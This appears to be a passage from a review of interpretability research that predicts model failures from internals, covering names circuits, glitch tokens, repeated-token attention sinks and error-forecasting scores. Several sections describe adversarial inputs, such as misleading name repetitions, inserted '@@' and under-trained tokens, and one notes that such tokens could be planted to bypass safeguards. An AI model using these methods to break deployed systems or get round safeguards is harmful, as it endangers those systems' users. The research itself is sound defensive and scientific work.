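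The internal account was more useful for explaining why the network failed. Training a one-layer network on more of the difficult sums made it learn faster, but neither this nor adding attention heads reduced its final loss. Adding a second layer did reduce the loss. Quirke and colleagues then trained 46 networks, most with two or three layers, on data with extra chains of carries and other difficult cases. Twenty-nine of them made fewer than 10 mistakes in a million questions.

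### Misleading a language model about names

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) derived a failure of GPT-2 small from its circuit. (This is a different Wang from the lead author of the KataGo attack.) GPT-2 small is a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, and it was not built for the experiment. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, it rated the recipient's name as more likely than the giver's.

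The team traced this ability to a circuit of 26 heads, in which three groups carry out the main steps. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the third group, the name movers, attend less to "John". The name movers then copy the name they still attend to, "Mary". The model therefore finds the recipient largely by ruling out the repeated name.

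This suggests attacking the model by repeating the recipient's name as well. The team wrote short passages to test this. In one, John and Mary go to a store, a middle sentence adds that Mary had a good day, and the model then has to name the person to whom John gives some milk. The control passages were the same except that the middle sentence used the giver's name.

| Passage | Model prefers the wrong name | Average lead of the right name, in score |
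|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.7% | 3.55 |
| Giver mentioned once more | 0.4% | 3.64 |
| Recipient mentioned once more | 23.4% | 1.23 |

The control shows that the extra sentence alone does not confuse the model. This is one of the clearest cases of predicting a failure from a circuit, because the team derived a class of inputs from the mechanism, then wrote examples and measured a large effect. Any user could type such a passage. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, with enough effort, someone could have found these examples without the circuit. Repeating a name is an obvious thing to try in a task about names.

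The absolute failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. Wang and colleagues compared only the two names, and the model gave the right one an average probability of 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which searches GPT-2 small's sparse features for signs of its errors, reports 79.7% accuracy on the same task.

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) complicates this success by testing the published circuit on sentences that repeat the recipient's name. With everything else ablated, the circuit did better than the full model. In the isolated circuit, only the second mention of the giver connects to the duplicate-token heads, so those heads never detect that the recipient's name is repeated too. The full model uses the same heads but also has connections from the repeated recipient.

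Anyone who ran the isolated circuit on the misleading passages would therefore have underestimated how often the model fails. The prediction came from a verbal description, "the model rules out repeated names", which was more general than the circuit and more accurate.

### Circuits on their worst inputs

Researchers usually judge a circuit by how well it matches the full model on average. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the inputs where the match is worst. They ran the full model on a sentence, then ran it again with activations from another sentence replacing everything outside the circuit. They compared the two sets of output probabilities, M for the model and C for the circuit, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

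D = sum over words w of M(w) × log(M(w) / C(w))

D is zero if the two agree exactly. They did this for a million pairs of sentences on each of three published circuits. The first is the circuit for names. The second completes documentation for computer code with the name of the next parameter. The third, the "greater-than" circuit, completes phrases such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year.

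| Circuit | Any replacement: average | Any replacement: worst | Matched replacement: average | Matched replacement: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Code documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

A matched replacement differs from the original only in the details that matter to the task, so for the names circuit, the object and the place stay the same. The original researchers tested their circuits this way, which makes the matched results the fairer comparison. These results still include large disagreements, and the names circuit's worst case is more than 15 standard deviations from its average.

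Some values of D look too large for the scores printed beside them, so the answers are easier to interpret. In each of the ten sentences listed for names where the circuit matched the full model worst, the model correctly chose the recipient and the circuit chose the giver. For example, when Jacob gives a necklace after an outing with Stephen, the model continues with "Stephen" and the circuit with "Jacob".

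Many of the worst sentences involve a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. This can't be the whole explanation, because four of the ten worst unmatched pairs involve a basketball. The sentences use only eight different objects, so other objects might cause larger disagreements.

These are errors in the explanation, since the full model completes the sentences correctly, but they can mislead anyone who uses a circuit to look for weaknesses. The names circuit would wrongly suggest that GPT-2 small confuses the names of people who exchange necklaces. A circuit can also miss a real weakness that arises in the components it leaves out, as the passages with a repeated recipient show.

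Random sampling gives limited protection. The team calculated that 1,736 random inputs are enough to put an upper limit on the 99th percentile of disagreement with 99% confidence, allowing a margin of half a percentage point. The disagreement could still be much larger on up to 1% of inputs, and an attacker can choose those inputs every time.

Redundancy is one reason mapped circuits are incomplete. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, the right name's lead fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Quirke and colleagues ran into the same problem with a network that both adds and subtracts. They had mapped its circuit by ablating components and keeping those that mattered, which missed a group of heads that could each replace the others. With only the mapped parts left, the six-digit network kept about half of its accuracy on subtractions with a positive answer. Restoring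 about ten components brought accuracy back to at least 94% of the original level.

The greater-than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its top choice of year matched the model's. Its main weakness was also predictable. After 1694, only the endings 95 to 99 are valid, while an early year allows almost any ending, so activations from a phrase with an early year distort the output most. A circuit can therefore match the model's top choice even in the worst cases tested, but a good average score is not enough to show that it will.

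### An attack on acronyms

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) combined a circuit with an automated attack in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They tested whether GPT-2 Small completed acronyms with the right letter in phrases such as "The Chief Executive Officer (CE".

The researchers first located the task's circuit. Using activation patching, they found three heads that seem to attend to the third word and copy its capital letter. These heads didn't show which words would cause errors, so the researchers used gradients to search for failures. They shifted the third word's vector in the direction that made an error more likely, replaced it with the vector of the nearest real noun, and repeated this until the model predicted the wrong letter.

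Among the 1,000 failing examples, third words beginning with A were about six times as common as in the original data, and those beginning with S about three times. The team located the fault within the circuit only after finding this pattern. One of the three heads, 10.10, contributed most to the errors by raising the score of Q on both groups of words.

The team therefore found the circuit first, then the failing inputs, and finally the faulty head. Although they had inspected the model before the attack, they explained its failures only afterward. The explanation is also incomplete, because the study does not show why the head confuses A and S with Q, or whether correcting it would fix the errors.

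Black-box testing would probably have worked as well. Although García-Carrasco and colleagues argue that trying every possible input quickly becomes impractical as inputs get longer, they varied only one word, chosen from a fixed list of nouns. Running the model on every noun on the list and counting errors by first letter would also have given the failure rate for each letter, which the study does not report.

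### Predicting which rule a network follows

A prediction from internals does not require a complete circuit. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training data equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones.

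| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | True | True | Training |
| `())` | False | False | Training |
| `())(` | True | False | Only in the final test |

The networks had one to three layers and differed in number of heads, random starting weights, order of training examples and weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small. All labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, but their labels for the new kind differed. Sixty-six followed the counting rule perfectly, and 28 gave the nesting rule's answer on at least 90% of the new strings. Another 18 used only the first bracket, a shortcut that had no visible effect on familiar strings. The remaining networks fell in between.

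To predict the rule, the team examined how much attention each head paid to every bracket when the network was about to answer. In `())(`, the third bracket is a violation because at that point two brackets have closed and only one has opened. A head "tracks violations" on a string if it pays more attention to every violation than to any other bracket, or less attention to every violation than to any other bracket. The team called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both violations and other brackets.

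They then predicted that any network with a hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed it. Of all the networks that mostly followed the rule, 68% had a detectable hierarchical head, and the other 32% had learned nesting without a detectable one.

The team also compared this with simpler predictors on networks not used for fitting. The scores below are AUCs, where random guessing scores 0.5.

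| Predictor | Random held-out networks | Networks with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, heads per layer and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For networks trained in familiar ways, the training settings alone predicted the rule better than the internals did. The internals became useful when the settings were new. The general attention statistics also did slightly better than the hierarchical heads, although they are not defined in terms of violations.

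### Heads that work against the rule they predict

Li and colleagues then tested whether the hierarchical heads cause networks to follow the nesting rule. They forced every head to spread its attention evenly and measured the effect on the new strings. After this change, networks with heads that had consistently attended to violations followed the nesting rule less often, as expected if those heads help apply it.

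The other common type, the sign-matching head, attends to violations only if the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones at the end of the string. Otherwise it attends to the remaining brackets. Networks with these heads followed the nesting rule more often after the change, so the heads had been interfering with the rule even though their attention patterns indicated it. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads may be a by-product of learning the rule or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

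The reversal appears when the team classifies heads by their behaviour on the new strings. But if they classify heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as the advance prediction requires, removing the attention patterns tends to weaken the nesting rule for both types. The classifications differ because a quarter of the heads that are sign-matching on familiar strings consistently attend to violations on the new ones.

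The experiment also shows why ablation on familiar data can mislead. Spreading the attention evenly reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average but often had a large effect on the new strings, and the two effects were only weakly correlated. A component that looks unimportant in ordinary tests may matter a lot on the unusual inputs that an attacker would choose.

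The team repeated the prediction with 79 six-layer language models that turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that has learned the grammar produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Both rules fit the training sentences. A head that attended strongly to the main verb's auxiliary predicted the grammatical rule with an AUC of 0.76, even though ablating such heads had almost no effect on the models' behaviour.

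Prediction without a causal explanation can be enough for a tester who only wants to know which networks to distrust. It is less useful for repairing a network, and it may stop working if a new training method breaks the correlation it relies on. Causal features may be more dependable in larger models. Li and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which causal features predicted errors better than non-causal ones did.

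In both experiments, the researchers designed the ambiguity, so they knew which inputs would separate the rules. A black-box tester with the same knowledge could find out which rule each network follows by testing it on a few strings like `())(`. The attention statistics don't require a definition of a violation, but fitting them requires many similar networks whose behaviour on the new inputs is already known.

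### Evidence from larger models

Later studies look for similar mechanisms in larger language models. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) found that small transformers add digits in one layer and handle carries in the next, and reported suggestive evidence of the same division in three models with 7 billion parameters. Finding a similar mechanism in a larger model doesn't establish that it will fail on the same sums. Quirke and colleagues don't claim that their results transfer to frontier models, and they cite an analysis that found Claude 3.5 Haiku combines lookup tables with estimates of the answer's size.

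*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) comes closest to deriving a failure in larger models. It starts from the hypothesis that a language model looks only one digit ahead for carries, calculates the highest accuracy this would allow, and compares that with the models' actual accuracy. The hypothesis implies more errors when more numbers are added. With two numbers, a column's carry is uncertain only if its digits add up to 9. With three, the column can receive a carry of 0, 1 or 2, so totals of 8, 9, 18 and 19 are all uncertain. The hypothesis therefore gives testers both a class of inputs and an accuracy limit to check.

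*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) starts from a known failure. Language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters make mistakes when closing the right number of brackets in computer code. The team found that many attention heads and neurons independently promote an answer. Some promote the right answer across a wide range of inputs, while others are unreliable, and the model fails when the unreliable ones outweigh the rest. Strengthening the reliable components raised some models' accuracy on the bracket task from 0% to around 100% without harming their general coding ability.

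That repair is more impressive than any result of the acronym study, but the researchers already knew about the errors. To predict errors, they would have to identify the unreliable components first, work out which untested inputs activate them most strongly, and then check whether the model fails on those inputs. Li and colleagues expect this kind of analysis to be harder in larger models, where a single attention head usually matters less and researchers rarely know which rules the model might have learned.

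## Failures of larger image and language models found by reading their internals

Full-size models are too large for anyone to map all their circuits. But researchers have predicted a few of their failures by studying a single layer or a few components, much as the circuit for names in GPT-2 small suggested which sentences would mislead it. Most of these failures are minor, but some were previously unknown, and one method works on almost any language model with public weights.

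### Turning a grey whale into a shark

An activation atlas is a map of what one layer of an image network represents. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* and applied it to InceptionV1, a convolutional network that won a well-known image classification contest in 2014. They built each atlas in four steps:

1. Run a million training images through the network and record one layer's activations at a random place in each image.
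2. Arrange the results on a plane so that similar activations lie close together, and divide the plane into a grid.
3. Average the activations in each cell, then generate a picture that would produce that average.
4. Estimate how much each cell supports each category the network can choose.

For a category c and activations h, the estimate in the last step is

support = h · (gradient of c's score with respect to h)

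To compare two categories, the team sorted the activations by how much more they supported one than the other. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", they noticed a detector among the activations favoring the shark that seemed to respond both to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball. This suggested that adding a baseball to a photo of a whale might make the network classify it as a shark. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photo of a grey whale, the network's top answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

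They found two similar cases. The network seemed to recognise scuba divers' air tanks with a detector for steam locomotives, and it associated noodles with woks rather than frying pans. For each pair of categories, the team then tried ten patches on 1,000 photos from the network's training set. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended category in about two out of five photos, or one out of two when the patch had the best size and was in the best corner. The team also tried patches of random noise, to check that the original patches did more than cover part of the animal. Patches showing unrelated objects would have been a stricter control, since any prominent object might change the network's answer.

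This was an advance prediction, since Carter and colleagues write that the atlas revealed these patches before they knew to look for them. Anyone who can add a picture to a photo can exploit the weakness. The researchers acknowledge that adversarial patches designed by an optimisation program work much more reliably, and they expect that another method would be better for finding such patches systematically. Many pairs of categories revealed nothing useful.

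An atlas also shows only activations that occur in the sampled images, so it would tend to miss rare cases such as large rings in Go.

### What image generators leave out

In June 2025, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues published a broader search, *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*. They took 10,000 captioned images from a public dataset and had four image generators produce new images from the same captions. A separate vision network, DINOv2, processed both the real and the generated images, and a sparse autoencoder divided its activations into 32,000 concepts. For each concept they computed

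δ = 1 / (1 + e^(r − g))

where r is the concept's average activation on the real images and g its average on the generated ones. A value of 0.5 means that the two averages are equal. The team called a concept suppressed if δ was below 0.1 and exaggerated if it was above 0.9, which corresponds to a difference of about 2.2 between the averages.

People already knew that image generators struggled with hands and with groups of four objects. The search also found less well-known gaps, including bird feeders, DVDs and the blank white areas of documents. All four generators failed to produce solid white on documents even when the caption specified it, while only Kandinsky left out pans. The generators also overused palm trees, wooden backgrounds and dark shadows under animals. Concepts that were rare in the real images tended to show larger differences between real and generated images.

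The method treats the image generators as black boxes and applies a sparse autoencoder to the internals of DINOv2, which had no part in producing the images. The results are therefore evidence that interpretability tools can organise the findings of an outside test without the tester listing the concepts in advance. The method would still miss concepts that DINOv2 represents poorly. The examples also come from the captions used for the search, so testing on new prompts would better show how often each failure occurs.

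### How a Claude model loses count

Many emails and code files have lines of limited width. To predict where a line will end, a language model has to count characters, although it receives only tokens. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In the main example, lines can have up to 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word, "aluminum", would add ten more, including the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model should start a new line.

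The model goes through three stages:

1. Attention heads in the first layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. They represent the total as a position along a curve, mostly within six dimensions.
2. Other heads compare the total with the width of earlier lines. They rotate one curve relative to the other so that a count matches a slightly larger width, which makes the heads respond strongly when the line is nearly full. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they estimate how many characters are left.
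3. Later layers compare this estimate with the length of the word the model is about to write.

The team confirmed that the model uses the count. Removing those six dimensions had a large effect only where a line break was due, and substituting a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism with probes and patching. They made little progress because they were probing for quantities that the model does not represent separately. They then used sparse features to work out which quantities to look for.

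They then examined what else the counting heads do in ordinary text. The symbol @@ marks a place where counting might sensibly restart in files that record changes to computer code. In these files, heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attended to @@ instead. If they did the same elsewhere, inserting @@ into normal prose should disrupt the count.

The team inserted @@ into the "aluminum" passage without changing the length of the line. The heads divided their attention between @@ and the previous line break, and the model no longer reliably predicted a new line. Inserting @@ also misled the model when the team asked it which of two pieces of text was shorter.

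To check whether any odd insertion would have the same effect, they tried 180 pairs of characters in the same place. The original probability of a line break was 0.79. Most pairs changed it moderately and left a line break as the top prediction. A few pairs, including @@, >> and }}, disrupted it badly, and most of these were symbols used in code. Pairs that diverted the heads' attention more tended to change the prediction more.

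Gurnee and colleagues chose @@ before testing it, and the change in attention supports their explanation. But they compared the 180 pairs on only one passage, and a misplaced line break does little harm. A black-box tester could also have found the failure with little effort by trying all of the about 9,000 pairs of keyboard characters. The mechanism gave a reason to try @@, but finding the mechanism took far more work than such a test would have. Gurnee and colleagues describe the geometric part of their analysis as time-consuming for researchers.

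Later studies suggest the mechanism is not universal. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in three open models and found clear ones only when the model could work out the quantity from individual tokens. A tester therefore can't assume that the same kind of distraction will disrupt every counting task.

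By contrast, *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* uses models' internals to explain a failure that was already known. Models that process both images and text miscount objects when there are more of them than in training. In tests with artificial Go boards, the researchers could still read the number from the visual part of the model with a probe, which rules out poor perception as the cause.

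### Tokens that a model barely saw in training

Developers usually build a model's vocabulary before training, often from different data, so some tokens appear rarely or never in the training text. A model may behave strangely when given one of these "glitch tokens", the best known of which is " SolidGoldMagikarp". *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents a way to list such tokens from a model's weights.

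Their main indicator is the length of each token's input vector in the model. When a token doesn't appear in a training step, only weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step, can change its input vector. The vector of a token that never appears therefore shrinks towards zero. Without weight decay, it keeps its starting value, which is usually small too.

Some models use the same vectors for input and output, and this indicator does not suit them. During training, such a model learns to give low scores to all tokens that are never the right answer, which moves their vectors in a common direction. Land and Bartolo average the vectors of some tokens known to be unused, call the result u, and compute for every other token

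distance = 1 − (e · u) / (|e| × |u|)

where e is the token's vector. A small distance suggests that the model hardly saw the token in training.

They then prompted each model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of its vocabulary. A token counted as confirmed if the model always gave it a probability below 1%, although the prompts made repetition very likely for normal tokens.

| Model | Tokens tested | Confirmed | Hit rate |
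|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.7B | 993 | 14 | 1.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 639 | 20 | 3.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2,540 | 556 | 21.9% |
| Gemma 2B | 5,117 | 3,161 | 61.8% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 2,966 | 2,450 | 82.6% |

Land and Bartolo give 5% to 50% as the typical range. Pythia has few bad tokens because its vocabulary and the model come from the same data, while Qwen extended a large vocabulary that OpenAI had built. The coding model StarCoder2 has several Swiss German words in its vocabulary because of a single file of word-game solutions.

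For one open model, OLMo, the researchers also tested the whole vocabulary. Of 49,575 tokens, 191 failed. The indicator's shortlist of 993 tokens contained 175 of these, so it found 92% of the failures with a fiftieth of the tests. This is a rare direct comparison between a prediction from weights and exhaustive testing from outside. Testing every token was feasible, so the indicator mainly saved computing.

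The general problem was already known, but most of the individual tokens were not, so each confirmed token counts as a small prediction made in advance. An attacker could put such a token on a web page or in a database that a model reads, and Land and Bartolo warn that this could break applications or help bypass safeguards.

The results also helped testers find failures in models with private weights. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shared a vocabulary with some open models, and OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many tokens from the resulting list. For example, they replaced a token with different text and then could not tell the two apart. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a 2025 post, similarly used the public weights of gpt-oss to choose a string of Cyrillic letters. When asked to repeat the string, GPT-5 replied with a Malayalam word meaning "people".

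*GlitchMiner* (2024) uses gradients to search for tokens that make the model's predictions unusually uncertain. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, found a Chinese glitch token in GPT-OSS-120B by analysing only its output weights, without running the model. Users had already reported that token widely, so the result shows that the check takes little compute but doesn't show that it finds new failures.

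*GlitchPatch*, published by Tang, Qi and colleagues in October 2026, cited reports that GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 still had glitch tokens. One of its examples is "fortawesome", the name of an icon library. A model described the library correctly when the name contained a space, but without the space the model described a game about building forts.

Tang and colleagues use a much broader definition, under which a token is a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. They tested every token on all three tasks and found that 17.2% of Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary and 11.9% of Qwen3.8 27B's are glitches. Because the definitions differ, these figures are not comparable with Land and Bartolo's.

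Their repair also leaves the model's internals alone. It replaces a glitch token with shorter tokens that spell the same text, choosing the combination that works best for that model. Across ten models, this fixed 85.1% of glitch tokens, 14.4 percentage points more than the best competing method. Reading the weights is a quick way to find glitch tokens, but testers can find and repair them without looking at the model's internals.

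### Why repeating a word confuses a model

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues reported that language models asked to repeat one word many times eventually produce unrelated text, which in ChatGPT's case sometimes included passages from its training data. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced this failure to the way models treat the first token of a text.

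Later layers often give the first token a very large share of their attention. This effect, known as an attention sink, seems to help models write fluently. To create one, a model has to identify the first token. In Llama 2, heads in the first layer tend to attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token can attend only to itself, because tokens can't attend to later ones, so the heads' output for it is different. One or two neurons in an early layer detect this difference and make the token's vector very large.

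A long repetition imitates this situation. Suppose that k ordinary tokens come first and one word then appears n times. If a head spread its attention evenly, the share on the ordinary tokens would be

k / (k + n)

If attention is spread evenly over 10 ordinary opening tokens and 1,000 repetitions of a word, the opening tokens receive about 1% of it. The rest goes to identical copies of the word, so the result is almost the same as if the word stood alone. Yona and colleagues prove that the influence of the opening tokens approaches zero as the repetitions increase, even when attention is uneven. The early neurons then respond to the repeated words as they would to a first token and enlarge their vectors too, which disrupts attention in later layers.

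Switching off these neurons greatly shrank the vectors of both the first token and the repeated words. The effect appeared after about 450 repetitions in the first Llama model, 1,000 in Llama 2 and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B. But some words, including "dust", did not produce attention sinks in Llama 2 even after many repetitions, so the explanation is incomplete.

In Llama 2, different heads detect the first token for different groups of tokens. From this mechanism, the team predicted that two different tokens from the same group would cause much the same error in a head as a repeated word does. When they tested pairs of word fragments from the same groups, the fragments' vectors became far larger than those of any other tokens except the usual first one. A filter that only blocks repeated words would miss such inputs.

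This confirmed the prediction inside the network, but Yona and colleagues did not measure how often these inputs make the model produce unrelated text or reveal training data. They found this way of recognising the first token only in Llama 2, although the other models they examined had similar neurons.

Their repair holds the responsible neuron's output at a normal value for every token after the first. Scores on five standard tests changed little, though Mistral 7B lost between 0.5 and 1.1 points on each. A filter for repetitions would avoid these side effects, but other inputs could still trigger the mechanism.

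Researchers have also used the internals of open-weight models to design attacks on safety training. Barez and colleagues list malicious exploitation as a risk of interpretability.

### What the successes have in common

| Failure | Published | Known beforehand? | A possible test from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball turns a whale into a shark | March 2019 | No | Paste objects onto photos and record changed answers |
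| Generators omit white areas on documents | June 2025 | Apparently not | The study itself was one |
| @@ upsets line breaks | October 2025 | Apparently not | Insert every pair of keyboard characters |
| Under-trained tokens | May 2024 | Only the type and some examples | Ask the model to repeat every token |
| Mixed tokens imitate repetition | March 2025 | Only for repeated words | Search about a billion pairs of tokens |

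In most cases where researchers read the failing model's own internals, they worked close to its input or output. A language model computes token vectors first, and the mechanisms for line breaks and repeated words begin in the first layers. The baseball detector appears in the last layer before the image network's scores. At either end, a researcher can connect an odd activation to a particular word or object fairly directly. KataGo's misjudgement of rings, by contrast, seems to build up over many layers.

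The failures were also easy to confirm. Testing a model takes only one input, and anyone can see whether it has repeated a word or called a whale a shark. A weakness in Go is harder to confirm because it requires both a misjudged position and a way to reach that position in play.

Failures that are easy to confirm are also easier to find by black-box testing. Reading internals would be most valuable where there are too many inputs to try, and the mixed-token case comes closest to that. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens, which form about a billion ordered pairs, and the mechanism narrows these to a few groups. But this case also has the weakest confirmation of the language-model cases, because nobody measured the effect on the model's output.

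Only Land and Bartolo report how many of their predictions failed. Carter and colleagues mention that some comparisons revealed nothing but do not count them, and Gurnee and colleagues describe one successful idea. These cases show that reading internals can reveal new failures in full-size models, but only Land and Bartolo's work on tokens gives a tester any idea of how often it will.

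## Forecasting which answers of a language model will fail

A tester who only needs to know which answers to distrust does not need an explanation of why the model fails. A score that estimates how likely the model is to get each input wrong would be enough. Such a score is also easier to evaluate than an explanation of the mechanism, because researchers can compute it for thousands of inputs and count its correct and incorrect predictions.

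The simplest score for forecasting whether an answer will fail is the model's confidence, the probability it gave to the words of its answer. Computing it requires only the model's outputs. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether internals give a better score, especially on unusual inputs.

### Causal variables and two ways to use them

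Huang and colleagues start from an existing account of how a model solves a task. In that account, a causal variable is an intermediate quantity that determines the answer. In the sentences about Mary and John, for example, the model has to produce the name that appears only once, and the variable is whether that name came first or second.

To find where the model stores the variable, the team used a targeted form of activation patching. It takes two inputs, a base and a source, and computes

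new activations = (I − QᵀQ) × base activations + QᵀQ × source activations

The matrix Q selects a limited set of directions. The new activations match the source along those directions and the base along all others. If the source's answer came second, the model should now choose the second name in the base sentence. The team trained Q to make such swaps work as often as possible, using 10,000 pairs of inputs that the model had answered correctly.

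Counterfactual simulation then scores the model's answer to a new input:

1. Run the model on the new input and record its answer and the activations that hold the variable.
2. Choose several other inputs that the model is known to answer correctly.
3. Copy the variable's activations into each of those runs and leave everything else alone.
4. Count how often the model gives the answer that the copied value implies.

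For example, if the model chose the first name in the new sentence, the copied activations should make it choose the first name in the other sentences too. A low score suggests that the model reached its answer without its usual mechanism, so the answer is more likely to be wrong.

Value probing is an alternative that takes less compute. The team trains a linear classifier to tell the variable's possible values apart, such as "first" and "second", using only the directions that Q selects. The score for a new input is the probability of the most likely value. It is low when the activations fall between the values or far from all of them.

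Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, unlike an ordinary correctness probe, which learns to separate right answers from wrong ones directly and needs many examples of both.

### Scores on familiar and altered inputs

The main tests ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on five tasks. It had to pick the name that was not repeated, judge whether a price fell within a range, name a city's country, answer multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test of academic subjects, and obey an instruction to reveal nothing about Harry Potter. The team also changed the prompts in ways that lowered the model's accuracy but kept the task the same.

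AUC here means AUC-ROC, the chance that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one (0.5 for guessing). For each row, the table uses the best version of the confidence score and the best version of counterfactual simulation.

| Task | Prompts | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Familiar | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.804 | 0.999 |
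| Names | Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Prices | Familiar | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.888 | 0.907 |
| Prices | Another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Countries | Familiar | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.603 | 0.924 |
| Countries | Unusual examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| MMLU | Familiar | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.798 | 0.785 |
| MMLU | Misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
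| Harry Potter | Familiar | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.774 | 0.919 |
| Harry Potter | Reworded | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

On familiar prompts, ordinary probes did about as well as counterfactual simulation, and better on prices and Harry Potter. Ordinary probes often did much worse on altered prompts. On a reworded names task, the ordinary probe fell to 0.444, worse than guessing. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten altered settings, and its average AUC-ROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods.

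An experiment with the countries task shows the difference most clearly. The prompt named two cities in the same country, along with that country, and then asked about a city in another country. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the best confidence score fell to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

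These results are good, but some of the tasks limit their usefulness. A short program can find the name that is not repeated or compare a price with two limits, so a tester would not need a forecast for these tasks. In the names task, the method can also infer the expected position from the input instead of from the model's answer. That amounts to using the right answer, which may partly explain the near-perfect scores.

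Counterfactual simulation also depends on knowing how the model does the task. For MMLU, researchers could describe only how the model picks among lettered options, not how it answers questions on law or algebra, and the method had little or no advantage over using the model's confidence. Some early-layer activations had a strong causal effect on the answer but still predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is right.

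The usual mechanism may itself produce a wrong value, which is a more serious problem for finding blind spots. Suppose Wu is right that KataGo counts one eye of a ring repeatedly and therefore rates the ring as safe. Copying the resulting internal value into ordinary positions would make KataGo rate other groups as safe too, as that value implies. If the tester took the expected result from KataGo's own evaluation, counterfactual simulation would give this error a high score.

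### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposed a contest that poses a harder version of the problem. It is a companion to the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), an annual competition for AI systems on unseen mathematical problems. An entry receives a problem and a model that solves it, and must predict whether the model would still succeed on altered versions.

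The organisers planned to use 180 olympiad-level problems, half of them never published, and keep 30 for the test. Mathematicians turned the solutions into short programs, so the organisers can change the numbers in a problem and compute the new answer. Other changes reword the problem, rename its variables, move it to a different setting, or add typos or irrelevant details. Experts also write versions that exploit an unstated assumption or have no solution. In early trials, rewording one problem cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%, and typos in another cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%.

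Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break*, who entered the contest, describe how the organisers label each case. They take only problems that the model always solves in the original form, and compute

largest drop = max over types of alteration of (original accuracy − accuracy on altered versions)

The model's solution counts as robust if the largest drop is at most 10 percentage points and as spurious if it is at least 25. Cases in between have no label.

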